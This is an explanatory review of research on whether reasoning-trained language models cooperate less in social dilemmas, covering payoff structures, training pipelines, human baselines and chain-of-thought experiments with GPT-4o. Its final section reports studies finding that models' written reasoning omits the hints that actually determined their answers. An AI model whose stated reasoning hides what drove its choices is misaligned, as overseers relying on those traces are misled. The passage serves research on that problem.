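# Whether reasoning-trained language models cooperate less in social dilemmas

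## The games, their payoffs and how the models are trained

Economists measure cooperation between people with small money games, which language models can also play. Reasoning models are trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Papers published in 2025 reported that these models cooperate much less in the games than ordinary chat models do. Later studies have examined whether this holds across developers and games, and whether it is caused by the training, the deliberation itself or the way the experimenter describes the game.

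Most of the games are social dilemmas, in which each player gains by not cooperating, yet all are better off if all cooperate. A player cooperates by taking an action that lowers its own payoff and benefits the others, and defects by not taking it. The stakes are hypothetical. A prompt describes the rules and the points in plain text, and the model replies with a choice.

### The dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma

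In the dictator game, one player holds 100 points and decides once how many to give to a partner, who starts with none and makes no decision. A player who cares only about their own points gives nothing. Li and Shirado (2025) used this version in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. Each point given is worth one point to the partner, so the two totals always add up to 100. No choice makes both players better off, so the game tests generosity and is not strictly a social dilemma.

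In the prisoner's dilemma both players have a move. Li and Shirado start each of them with 100 points. Each either gives all 100 to the other, in which case the experimenter doubles the gift, or keeps them, and neither sees the other's choice beforehand. The payoffs, with the player's own first, are:

| | Partner gives | Partner keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player gives | 200, 200 | 0, 300 |
| Player keeps | 300, 0 | 100, 100 |

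Keeping earns a player 300 points instead of 200 if the partner gives, and 100 instead of 0 if the partner keeps. Because keeping is 100 points better either way, a self-interested player doesn't need to guess what the partner will do. Game theorists call such an action dominant. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation between language models, defines action a as strictly dominating action a′ for player i if u_i(a, a_−i) > u_i(a′, a_−i) for every a_−i, where u_i is the player's payoff and a_−i is everyone else's choices.

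If both players follow the dominant action and keep, each gets 100, although each would get 200 if both gave. Mutual keeping is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual giving is not an equilibrium because either player could get 300 instead of 200 by keeping. The prisoner's dilemma in *CoopEval* has payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1, which are Li and Shirado's divided by 100, so the two studies test different models with the same incentives but different wording.

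### The public goods game

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each player receives an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all players, including those who put in nothing. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, give the payoff of player i as

π_i = (e − c_i) + α·Σc_j / N

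where e is the endowment, c_i is the player's own contribution, Σc_j is the sum of all contributions (the player's own among them), N is the number of players and α is the multiplier.

Moving one token from pocket to pool lowers the first term of a player's payoff by 1 and raises the second by α/N. This ratio is the marginal per-capita return, the amount each player receives from one token contributed by anyone. When α is less than N, the ratio is below 1, so a contributor loses 1 − α/N on every token, whatever the others do. Contributing nothing is then the dominant strategy, and the only Nash equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. But when α is greater than 1, the group gets back more than one token for each token contributed, so total payoffs are highest when everyone contributes everything. The game is therefore a social dilemma only when α is between 1 and N.

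In Li and Shirado's game, four players each have 100 points and choose whether to put all or none of them into a shared pool. The experimenter doubles the pool and divides it equally, so a contribution of 100 points gives 50 to each player, including the contributor. The marginal per-capita return is therefore 2/4, or 0.5.

| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
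| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

Contributing lowers a player's own payoff by 50 points, however many of the others contribute. If all four players contribute, they earn 200 each, and if none does, they keep 100 each. A lone contributor ends with 50 and a lone defector with 250.

Other experiments use different parameters, which matters when comparing their cooperation rates. The *CoopEval* version has three players and a multiplier of 1.5. Its marginal per-capita return is again 0.5, but full cooperation raises everyone's payoff by half instead of doubling it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use seven players, endowments of 20 tokens and a multiplier of 1.6. If all seven share one pool, the marginal per-capita return is only about 0.23, so a player loses about 77 per cent of any contribution, compared with 50 per cent in Li and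 Shirado's game. That difference alone could lead a model to contribute less in the seven-player game.

Dominance also assumes that a player cares only about its own points. Suppose instead that it values each point someone else receives at w of its own. In Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, a player who gives loses 100 points and its partner gains 200, so this player gives if w is above one half. In their public goods game, a player who contributes loses 50 points and the other three gain 150 in total, so it contributes if w is above one third. In the dictator game, the player gives up one point for each point the other receives, so it gives only if w is above 1. An even split there suggests a liking for equality, which this weighting leaves out. A player with w at 0.4 would contribute in the public goods game, defect in the prisoner's dilemma and give nothing as dictator, so different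 choices in different games are not by themselves a sign of inconsistency.

### Repeated play and backward induction

The discussion so far assumes that the game is played only once (a one-shot game). Repeating the game changes players' incentives because they can respond to a defection by defecting in the next round. The best-known strategy for doing this is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

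In a repeated version of the prisoner's dilemma above, each round is followed by another with probability δ, the continuation probability. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates earns 200 a round, for an expected total of 200/(1 − δ). A player who always defects earns 300 in the first round and 100 in each later round, for an expected total of 300 + 100δ/(1 − δ). Always cooperating earns at least as much as always defecting when δ is at least one half, which means the game lasts at least two rounds on average. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns more than always cooperating only when δ is below one half. In the four-player public goods game, if the other three players contribute until someone defects and never contribute again after that, the same calculation gives a threshold of one third.

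So a purely self-interested player can have good reason to cooperate, but repetition does not always make cooperation the best choice. The best reply to partners who always defect is still to defect, so universal defection remains an equilibrium of the repeated game at any δ.

The argument also fails if the players know which round is the last. In a game of ten rounds, nothing follows round ten, so it is a one-shot game and both players defect. Their choices in round nine then cannot affect round ten, so they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to round eight and so on back to the start. Because of this backward induction, Tewolde and colleagues call it crucial to rational cooperation that players do not know when repetition ends. Backward induction assumes that each player is self-interested and expects the others to be self-interested and to reason the same way. A player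 who doubts any of this may have reason to cooperate in early rounds.

Two other games in *CoopEval* depend on such step-by-step elimination. In the trust game, the first player chooses whether to invest and the second chooses whether to share the returns or keep them. If the first invests, each gets 10 when the second shares, while the first gets 0 and the second 20 when the second keeps. If the first does not invest, the first gets 6 and the second 2 when the second chose to share, and each gets 4 when the second chose to keep. Keeping is dominant for the second player. The first player has no dominant action and declines to invest only after working out that the second will keep. In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a price from 2 to 5 dollars. Both receive the lower price, but if the prices differ, the player who named the lower one gets 2 dollars more and the other gets 2 dollars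 less. Naming 4 is never worse than naming 5 and is sometimes better. Once 5 is eliminated, the same is true of 3 against 4, and then of 2 against 3. Two players who reason this way get 2 dollars each, although they would get 5 each if both named 5.

The prompt's wording about future interaction is therefore part of the game. Li and Shirado tell the model in their single-round prompts that future interaction is uncertain, in order to limit end-of-game effects. The payoff table is that of a one-shot dilemma, but given this wording, a model may reasonably allow for a second meeting. Defection is the dominant action in such an experiment only if there is no later interaction.

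### Punishment and the ultimatum game

Groups of people often sustain cooperation by punishing those who do not contribute, even when the punisher also loses something. Li and Shirado test whether language models do the same in two games. In second-party punishment, each player may give the other 50 points, which the experimenter doubles. In the prompt, the model has given and its partner has not, which leaves the model with 50 points and the partner with 200. The model may then pay 6 points to remove 30 from the partner. In third-party punishment, the model is a bystander. Participant B has taken from participant C, gaining 30 points while C loses 50, and the model may pay 6 points to remove 30 from B.

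In a one-shot game the punisher gets nothing back for those 6 points. Any benefit goes to people who later meet a better-behaved B, so each player would prefer that someone else did the punishing. Economists call this the second-order dilemma. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues build it into a repeated public goods game. In each of 15 rounds, a player chooses between a group that allows sanctions and one that does not. Members of the first group receive 20 extra tokens, and each token they spend either takes 3 tokens from another member or gives that member 1. If everyone joins the sanctioning group and nobody spends tokens on sanctions, each player earns 52 tokens a round when all contribute fully and 40 when nobody contributes.

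In the ultimatum game, a proposer with 100 points offers some of them to a responder, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who wants only points accepts any positive offer, since even 1 point is more than 0, and a proposer who foresees this offers as little as possible. Li and Shirado make the model the responder and ask for the lowest offer it would accept. A higher minimum means that it would give up more points to punish an unequal split.

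### How a language model is trained

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts in stages. Each stage rewards something different, so any of them might change how the model plays. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models that is a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate versions from every stage.

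Training starts with the model learning to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or fragment of a word. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. The result is a base model, which continues text in the many styles of its sources but does not consistently answer questions. The developers included some instructions and worked reasoning in the second batch, so the training stages are not completely separate.

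The model next trains on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses, and learns to respond in the same way. This step is called supervised fine-tuning. The model then goes through preference training, which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. A developer can train a second network, a reward model, to predict these judgements and then reward the language model for high scores, or can adjust the language model on the pairs directly. Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on these methods, that demonstrations teach form and preference tuning teaches taste. A model that has been through both steps, but has not been trained for extended reasoning, is usually called a chat model.

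The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer instead of a person or a reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes the procedure. For a mathematics problem, the model must put its final answer in a fixed place, where a rule compares it with the correct one. For a programming problem, a compiler runs the code against test cases. A second, equally weighted reward covers format, mainly whether the reasoning appears between designated markers. The model makes 16 attempts at each question. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are correct and all keep the format, each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

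DeepSeek applied this directly to a base model, without demonstrations, to produce R1-Zero. During training, the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and its responses grew longer although it was not rewarded for length. The reward does not depend on another player, a fair division or a joint payoff, so any effect on cooperation would be a side effect. Experiments are needed to determine whether there is one.

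Reasoning models rarely go through the four stages just once and in order. DeepSeek-R1 was trained first on a few thousand demonstrations of readable reasoning, then with reinforcement learning, then on more demonstrations that included ordinary writing, and finally with reinforcement learning again. That final round used preference rewards only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps. Models can also be trained to reason at length without verifiable rewards. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes training in which models reason at length and a reward model for human preference scores the outcome.

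Models that answer without a reasoning trace may also have been trained by reinforcement with verifiable rewards. Olmo 3 has a Think version and an Instruct version, which answers without a trace, and both received this training. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model starts from the weights the Think model had after training on demonstrations, then trains on about 2.2 million examples from which the developers stripped the reasoning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate reinforcement runs for an instruct model and a thinking model, which never share weights but both use verifiable rewards. If two such siblings differ in how much they cooperate, the reason cannot simply be that only one of them had this kind of reinforcement.

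### Reasoning models and thinking modes

Some developers release a reasoning model with different weights from their chat model. Others release one model with a thinking mode, a setting that controls whether it reasons at length before answering. Studies of cooperation often group the two kinds of model together, but results from the two support different conclusions.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Alibaba trained a family of models to answer with or without reasoning. The largest models first learn from demonstrations of long reasoning, and are then trained with reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers. Next, the developers train them on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning, so that one set of weights can do both. A final round of reinforcement learning covers more than 20 kinds of task, including tasks that reward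 helpful and engaging answers. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), turning thinking off places an empty reasoning block at the start of the model's reply, which the model has learned to follow with a direct answer. Smaller models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, skip most of this sequence and learn both modes by imitating the larger ones.

So a Qwen3 model still carries the effects of reasoning training in its weights when its thinking mode is off. The same caution applies to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because *Claude's extended thinking* (Anthropic, 2025) describes its thinking mode as the same model given more time. Anthropic also says it did not apply its usual character training to the model's thought process, which can read as more detached than the answers. This difference could matter in a social game.

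Li and Shirado compare five pairs, each with one model labeled reasoning and the other non-reasoning. Three pairs consist of separately released models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. The models in these pairs differ in both training and amount of deliberation. DeepSeek documents that it trained R1 from the V3 base model. Li and Shirado assume that the OpenAI and Google pairs also share a foundation, because developers usually release models of one family close together. The remaining two pairs are Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B, each with thinking on and off. The weights in these pairs stay fixed, so a difference in play reflects deliberation in a model already capable of it. Measuring the effect of deliberation without reasoning training requires asking a chat model to reason step by step, while measuring the effect of the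 training alone requires comparing versions of a model from before and after it with deliberation held equal.

Effort levels have since replaced the on-off setting for reasoning. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.6 lists six, from none to max. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, newer Claude models determine for each request whether to reason and for how long, and the effort level only makes reasoning more or less likely. At medium effort, they may skip reasoning on a simple query. A model could well treat a dictator game as a simple query because it takes only a few lines to state, so an experimenter who wants to measure deliberation has to check each response for reasoning rather than rely on the setting.

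## Evidence that chat models gave and cooperated more than people

### How much people give and cooperate

Decades of experiments on people provide a baseline for judging whether a model's cooperation rate is high or low. For the dictator game, the usual benchmark is a 2011 meta-analysis by Christoph Engel, in which dictators gave away 28.3 per cent of their money on average. About 36 per cent gave nothing, so the rest gave an average of roughly 44 per cent. In the ultimatum game, where the other player can reject the offer, a 2004 meta-analysis by Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen found that proposers offered 40 per cent on average and responders rejected 16 per cent of offers. In public goods games with the linear payoffs described earlier, people contribute about 38 per cent of their endowment, according to a 2003 meta-analysis by Jennifer Zelmer.

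A common figure for human cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is 37 per cent, the laboratory rate that Brookins and DeBacker (2024) use as their benchmark in *Playing games with GPT*. But human cooperation varies widely between experiments. In a 1995 meta-analysis by David Sally, it averaged 47.4 per cent across 37 studies and ranged from 5 to 96.9 per cent. The payoffs explain some of this variation. *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) pooled 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. In one-shot games, the variation depended mostly on how much a player risks by cooperating alone, and in games with a fixed number of rounds, on how much a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. A fair comparison therefore needs people and models to play the same game.

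### First results with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Brookins and DeBacker ran their simulations in June 2023 with GPT-3.5, the model then used in the free version of ChatGPT. It cooperated in about 65 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37 per cent for people. In the dictator game, it also divided the money more evenly than people do.

In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4 play six games under the same instructions as human players. The human data came from 88,595 people, mostly college and high school students, who had played on MobLab, an online classroom platform. Each chatbot played each role 30 times in separate sessions.

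In the first round of their five-round prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated in 91.7 per cent of sessions and GPT-3.5 in 76.7 per cent, while 45.1 per cent of people cooperated. In a four-player public goods game with a marginal per-capita return of 0.5, both chatbots contributed more than people on average. In the dictator game, GPT-4 gave away exactly half in every session. Both chatbots always gave something, although many people gave nothing. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI chat model, cooperated 95 to 96 per cent of the time in Li and Shirado's one-shot games.

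The title refers to a statistical test in which the researchers drew one action at random from a chatbot's choices and one from the human choices, then checked which was more common among people. GPT-4 did at least as well as a randomly chosen person in most of the games. The prisoner's dilemma was an exception, because most people defected and GPT-4 usually cooperated.

Mei and colleagues also estimated what the chatbots' choices would maximise. They assumed that a player maximises

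b × (own payoff) + (1 − b) × (partner's payoff)

where b is 1 for a purely self-interested player and 0.5 for one who maximises the two players' total. The value that best fitted both chatbots was 0.5, and for people it was 0.6. Dividing 1 − b by b gives the weight w from the previous section, the value a player places on one point for someone else. It is 1 for the chatbots and about 0.67 for people. A player with w = 1 cooperates in both the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game in Li and Shirado's version. But so does a player with w = 0.67, and most people in the MobLab data defected. People differ too much for a single weight to describe them well, and the formula predicted their choices less accurately than the chatbots'.

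The formula also doesn't explain why GPT-4 split the money equally as dictator, because every division gives the same total. So Mei and colleagues tried a second version, which takes the square root of each payoff before weighting it. With equal weights, an even split of 100 dollars is then the best choice, giving √50 + √50, or about 14.1, while keeping everything gives √100, or 10.

Even so, GPT-4 was not generous in every role. As responder in the ultimatum game, it most often said it would accept 1 dollar out of 100, which is the self-interested answer, though a second cluster of its answers was at 50 dollars. It accepted 1 dollar in most sessions when the prompt told it to play as a mathematician, but usually demanded 50 when told to play as a legislator.

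### How the models responded to defection

In the data from Mei and colleagues, every GPT-4 session that opened with cooperation switched to defection if the other player defected in round one. In later rounds, the chatbots often went back to cooperating even when the other player kept defecting.

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) studied much longer games. It tested GPT-3.5 and two chat models from Meta, Llama 2 and Llama 3, each with 70 billion parameters. Each model played 100 games of 100 rounds against an opponent that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, varied from 0 to 1. The prompt instructed the model to get as many points as possible in the long run. Because the opponent's moves did not depend on the model's, the model earned fewer points each time it cooperated than it would have by defecting.

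Llama 2 almost always defected against opponents that cooperated up to 40 per cent of the time, but shifted sharply to cooperation once the opponent's rate passed 60 to 70 per cent. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 20 to 40 per cent of rounds even against mostly hostile opponents, but did not cooperate fully even with one that never defected. Llama 3 cooperated almost every time with the opponent that always cooperated, but in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds against every other opponent. The title therefore fits Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 better than Llama 3, which Fontana and colleagues describe as exploitative and closer to human play.

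This comparison with people is weaker than the MobLab study's because Fontana and colleagues used human strategies reported in earlier experiments, in which people had played other people rather than random opponents. They checked that the models understood the game by asking about the rules, past moves and scores, and accuracy was 80 to 100 per cent on most questions.

The researchers also found that some apparent forgiveness came from poor use of a long prompt. Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 began defecting within 5 to 10 rounds. With the full history in its prompt, it then drifted back toward cooperation and cooperated fully after round 50. When the prompt held only the last ten rounds, Llama 2 kept defecting, so the researchers used that setting for the main experiment.

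Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, reached a less favourable conclusion about GPT-4. Their prisoner's dilemma lasted ten rounds and labelled the two actions F and J. Each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected, and a lone defector got 10 while the other player got 0. One opponent was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round but never again after the program's defection.

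From round two onwards, this earned GPT-4 90 points and the program nothing, whereas forgiving the program would have earned them 72 each. A player maximising the combined score, as Mei and colleagues inferred GPT-4 does, would have forgiven it, because mutual cooperation gives the pair 16 points a round and exploiting a cooperator gives them only 10. GPT-4 tended to start by cooperating in both experiments, but what it did next differed. The experiments also differed in payoffs, length and instructions, any of which could be the reason.

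Akata and colleagues tested whether their prompt was responsible by changing the order and labels of the options, the cover story, and the unit of payment. Joint cooperation stayed at or below 10 per cent in all but two of the combinations of order, label and unit. When they told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds. When they told it that other players sometimes make mistakes, however, it started cooperating again, as people do when given the same information.

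Permanent defection is the equilibrium in a game of known length, but GPT-4 probably did not reach it by backward induction. Its play did not change in the last round or when the researchers varied the probability that the game would continue.

### Ultimatum offers and changing partners in 2026

By 2026, researchers were testing a wider range of models, and the results were less uniform. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, a University of Chicago working paper, had six models play the ultimatum game with between 10 and 10,000 dollars at stake. Each model either played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was either a person or another AI. The researchers collected about 50 answers for each combination. The averages, as percentages of the total, were:

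| Model | Offer as proposer | Lowest share accepted as responder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | 36.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1 | 16.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | 0.2 |

People usually offer 40 to 50 per cent. Two of the six models offered well above half on average, which Araujo and Uhlig call an "altruistic mode". Three others offered less than people do. GPT-5 mini, a reasoning model, offered the least, but Gemma, an ordinary chat model, offered less than the DeepSeek model, which learned to reason by training on R1's outputs.

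An average can also hide large differences in how the same model behaves. Llama 3.3 offered more than 90 per cent of a 10-dollar total when it played for itself against another AI, but only about 20 per cent when it advised a person. Four of the six models also offered a smaller share as the total rose, although the best share to offer does not depend on the total for a player who cares only about money.

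A large offer in this game need not be altruistic, since a proposer whose offer is refused gets nothing. This reason often appeared in the models' written explanations. In one case, Mistral advised a person to keep 1 dollar and offer 9 to be more certain of getting something. But the models offered more than they themselves would have required. Llama 3.3, for example, offered 44 per cent on average and would have accepted 10. A model that offered everything could also have misread the task, because the reply format had separate amounts to "keep" and "distribute", while the question described the whole sum as money to distribute.

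Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, tested whether models adjust to their partners as people do. They compared five small open models with people who had played 100 rounds with the same payoffs. The people cooperated in 56.1 per cent of rounds when they kept the same partner, but in only 28.5 per cent when partners changed, as the theory of repeated games would suggest.

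The models did not follow this pattern. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both conditions. Gemma cooperated in 93 per cent of rounds with a fixed partner and 88 per cent with changing ones, and Falcon cooperated in more than 87 per cent in both conditions. Llama 3.1 and Phi cooperated more when partners changed, with Phi's rate rising from 28 to 50 per cent. With a fixed partner, Phi cooperated half as often as people did, and it was the only one of the five models to cooperate less than people.

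This study is small, apparently with a single run of 100 rounds for each model and condition. Its prompt always named the cooperative choice, blue, before the alternative, yellow. Akata and colleagues had excluded several small open models, including Falcon 7B, from their main experiments because these models chose the first option more than 95 per cent of the time. Qwen's perfect record and Falcon's very high one might therefore reflect the order of the options rather than a tendency to cooperate.

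Some separate evidence suggests that chat models can be insensitive to the structure of a game. In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*, GPT-3.5 played with its neighbours in a network. Its cooperation rate stayed near 50 per cent whether the benefit-to-cost ratio of cooperating was above or below the number of neighbours, a comparison that helps people judge when cooperation is worthwhile.

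### Possible explanations

Unlike most human participants, the models had no real money to lose, which could have made them all more cooperative. But the money was imaginary for every model Araujo and Uhlig tested, so the lack of stakes cannot explain why Llama 3.2 offered 68 per cent and GPT-5 mini less than 8. It also does not easily explain why some models became less generous when the imaginary sum was larger.

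The models may also recognise a famous experiment from their training text. This could make them more or less cooperative, since textbooks present defection as the rational choice and the experimental literature reports that people often share. Disguising the game gave mixed results. Most models cooperated heavily when Gao and Raffo called the choices blue and yellow, but GPT-4 still refused to forgive when Akata and colleagues called them F and J. A model might still identify the game from its payoffs alone, so neither disguise rules out recognition. Araujo and Uhlig looked for signs of copying in the models' explanations and found almost none, though they warn that such explanations do not reliably show how a model reached its choice.

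The story around the game can matter as much as its name. Lorè and Heydari (2024), in *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, gave GPT-4 a one-shot prisoner's dilemma described as an interaction between friends. GPT-4 cooperated, explaining that without a second meeting, a single choice would be the only sign of trust between the friends. Textbooks treat the lack of a second meeting as a reason to defect.

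A third possibility, that models imitate the people whose writing they learned from, does not fit the data in its simplest form. A model that reproduced the range of human behaviour would defect in about half of the opening rounds in the MobLab game and give nothing in about a third of dictator games. A model that always made the most common human choice would defect in every opening round. GPT-4 did none of these things. Chat models also gave and cooperated more than the average person, which is itself a reason to doubt that they simply copy human play.

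Chat models might be copying an idealised picture of human behaviour. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2023), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, asked chatbots to predict how people would behave in dictator games. GPT-4 predicted how giving changes with the format and wording of the game, but overestimated how altruistic people are. The same may be true of the prisoner's dilemma. The Next Web's *A prisoner's dilemma shows AI's path to human cooperation* (2023) reported research in which ChatGPT's underlying model both cooperated more than people and overestimated how much people cooperate. However, defection is dominant, so a self-interested player would defect even if it expected its partner to cooperate. To cooperate, the model would also need some tendency to return a favour or to follow the norm it attributes to people. Experiments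 with base models, which have learned only to predict text, test imitation more directly.

Araujo and Uhlig favour the explanation that the models were trained to be helpful. Preference training may teach a model to accommodate whoever it deals with, including an opponent in a game. That would naturally lead it to weight both players' payoffs equally. It would also explain why Llama 3.3 gave nearly everything away when it played for itself but kept most of the money for a person who had asked it for advice.

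But most of the models that behaved selfishly had been through similar training. Llama 2 and Llama 3 are chat models from the same company, but only Llama 3 exploited cooperative opponents. Akata and colleagues point out that GPT-4 played selfishly even though developers train such models to be benevolent assistants. If training for helpfulness raises cooperation, the effect must depend on the game and on how the developer does the training. None of these studies compared a model's play before and after that training.

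## What step-by-step deliberation does to cooperation

In the first experiment of a 2025 conference paper, Li and Shirado tested deliberation without reasoning training by asking the chat model GPT-4o to make the same decision with and without intermediate reasoning. This is the paper's only experiment in which a model without reasoning training deliberates. The others compare reasoning models with non-reasoning ones and mix the two in groups.

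### GPT-4o with and without a chain of thought

In each condition, GPT-4o played 100 single-round trials of the four-player public goods game, in which contributing leaves a player 50 points worse off whatever the others do. When it answered directly, it contributed in 96 per cent of trials. In the chain-of-thought condition, it first had to write a set number of reasoning steps. With five or six steps, it contributed in just under 40 per cent of trials. Adding more steps made little further difference, and with 15 it contributed in 33 per cent.

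Li and Shirado also tested reflection, in which GPT-4o gave its answer and then received a second message: "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." Cooperation was 57.7 per cent lower with reflection. This must be a relative figure, because 100 trials can only give whole percentages. About 41 per cent of the final answers were therefore still cooperative. Both falls are far too large to be due to chance, but the gap between 33 and 41 per cent could easily be, because the margin of error on 100 trials is about 9 points either way.

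The reflection result is hard to interpret because a request to answer again may suggest that the first answer was wrong. Nearly all the first answers were cooperative, so almost any change had to be towards defection. A model that switched its answer 60 per cent of the time, regardless of its first answer, would contribute in 0.96 × 0.4 + 0.04 × 0.6 ≈ 41 per cent of trials, which is what the researchers found. Giving the same message to a model that had first defected would show whether reflection favours defection or only makes the model more likely to change its answer. The chain-of-thought result doesn't have this problem because there is no earlier answer to change. Its cooperation rate of 33 per cent is also clearly below the 50 per cent that random choice would produce.

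Some details of the procedure could still affect the size of the drop. Contributing was always Option A, and Li and Shirado acknowledge that they did not randomise the order. If GPT-4o favours the first option more when it answers directly than when it reasons, the measured effect of reasoning is too large. The chain-of-thought answers also had to follow a structured data format, while Li and Shirado describe the other responses as plain text. Format alone is unlikely to explain the result, since cooperation also fell with reflection, which used plain text. When GPT-4o wrote the wrong number of steps, the researchers prompted it again until it wrote the right number. This could bias the result if the discarded chains ended in cooperation more or less often than the ones they kept.

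### How the five steps lead to defection

Li and Shirado give the outline of one five-step chain that GPT-4o wrote. With the payoffs of the game filled in, where k is the number of other players who contribute, it runs as follows:

1. Clarify the objective. The prompt describes what players earn and ends by asking which option the model chooses. It does not set a goal, so the model has to supply one.
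2. Analyse the consequences of cooperating. The model's own payoff is 50 + 50k.
3. Analyse the consequences of defecting. The model's own payoff is 100 + 50k.
4. Compare the outcomes. Keeping the points pays 50 more, whatever k is.
5. Account for uncertainty and maximise self-interest. The model does not know k, but keeping is better for every value of k, so it keeps.

This is the standard dominance argument, and the arithmetic is correct. The answer depends on which quantity the model calculates in steps 2 and 3, and on the goal it names in step 5. The prompt contains no instruction to act out of self-interest. In the system prompt, the model is told only that it is taking part in a study and should read the instructions carefully and respond. By contrast, Fontana and colleagues explicitly told their models to get as many points as possible.

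The same steps lead to a different choice if the model compares something else:

| What the model compares | Contribute | Keep | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own points in this round | 50 + 50k | 100 + 50k | Keep |
| The group's total points in this round | 500 + 100k | 400 + 100k | Contribute |
| Own points if all four players choose alike | 200 | 100 | Contribute |
| Own expected points if the game may continue | 400 | 350 | Contribute |

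The second row is as clear as the first, because each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total whatever the others do. A model maximising that total could write five equally clear steps and contribute every time.

The comparison in the third row drops the assumption that the other players' choices are independent of the model's own. This could be reasonable if the other players were copies of the same model with the same prompt, but GPT-4o was told only that it was in a group with "three other participants". Under standard game theory, the comparison is invalid even for copies, because one player's choice does not cause the others'.

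The last row assumes that each round has a one-half chance of being followed by another, and that the other three players contribute until someone defects, then never contribute again. The game lasts two rounds on average, so a player who always contributes expects 200 points per round, or 400 in total. A player who always keeps their points expects 250 in the first round and 100 across all later rounds, or 350 in total.

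This last comparison is relevant because the prompt describes future interaction as uncertain. The fifth step also mentions uncertainty. Being unsure only about how many others will contribute this round makes no difference, but if the model is also unsure whether there will be another round and how the others would respond, the better choice depends on its beliefs. Suppose the chance of another round is one half, and the other three players are either the conditional cooperators described above, with probability q, or players who never contribute. Someone who contributes in round one and stops if the others do not expects 400q + 150(1 − q) points. Someone who always keeps expects 350q + 200(1 − q). Contributing is better when q is above one half, so even a self-interested player who deliberates carefully could contribute.

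GPT-4o's choice of goal is understandable, however, because the game counts points and many people would also assume the aim is to collect them. The outline is also a single example, and about a third of the 15-step chains ended in a contribution, so GPT-4o did not always reach the same conclusion.

Li and Shirado point out that the effect could have gone the other way, with quick answers favouring free-riding and considered ones favouring the group. They suggest that it did not because reasoning techniques have roots in programs built to beat people at games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss, and models may have inherited this competitive approach. That seems a weak explanation for this experiment, because an instruction to write numbered steps contains nothing competitive. A simpler possibility is that textbooks analyse public goods games in much the same order as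 GPT-4o did and conclude that a rational player keeps the money, and that asking for steps may lead the model to continue in that style. The experiment does not test either explanation.

### Whether the written reasoning causes the choice

Since the model and the game were the same in both conditions, the instruction to reason probably caused most of the fall in cooperation. Whether GPT-4o defected for the reasons it wrote down is less certain. A language model generates each word from all the text before it, so the reasoning steps can influence the conclusion. But the model may also be already likely to give a particular answer before it starts reasoning, and write steps that fit that answer.

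Research on other tasks shows that written reasoning can leave out what determined an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem without planted hints. Models sometimes answered yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked separately whether Y is greater than X, and gave a plausible argument each time.

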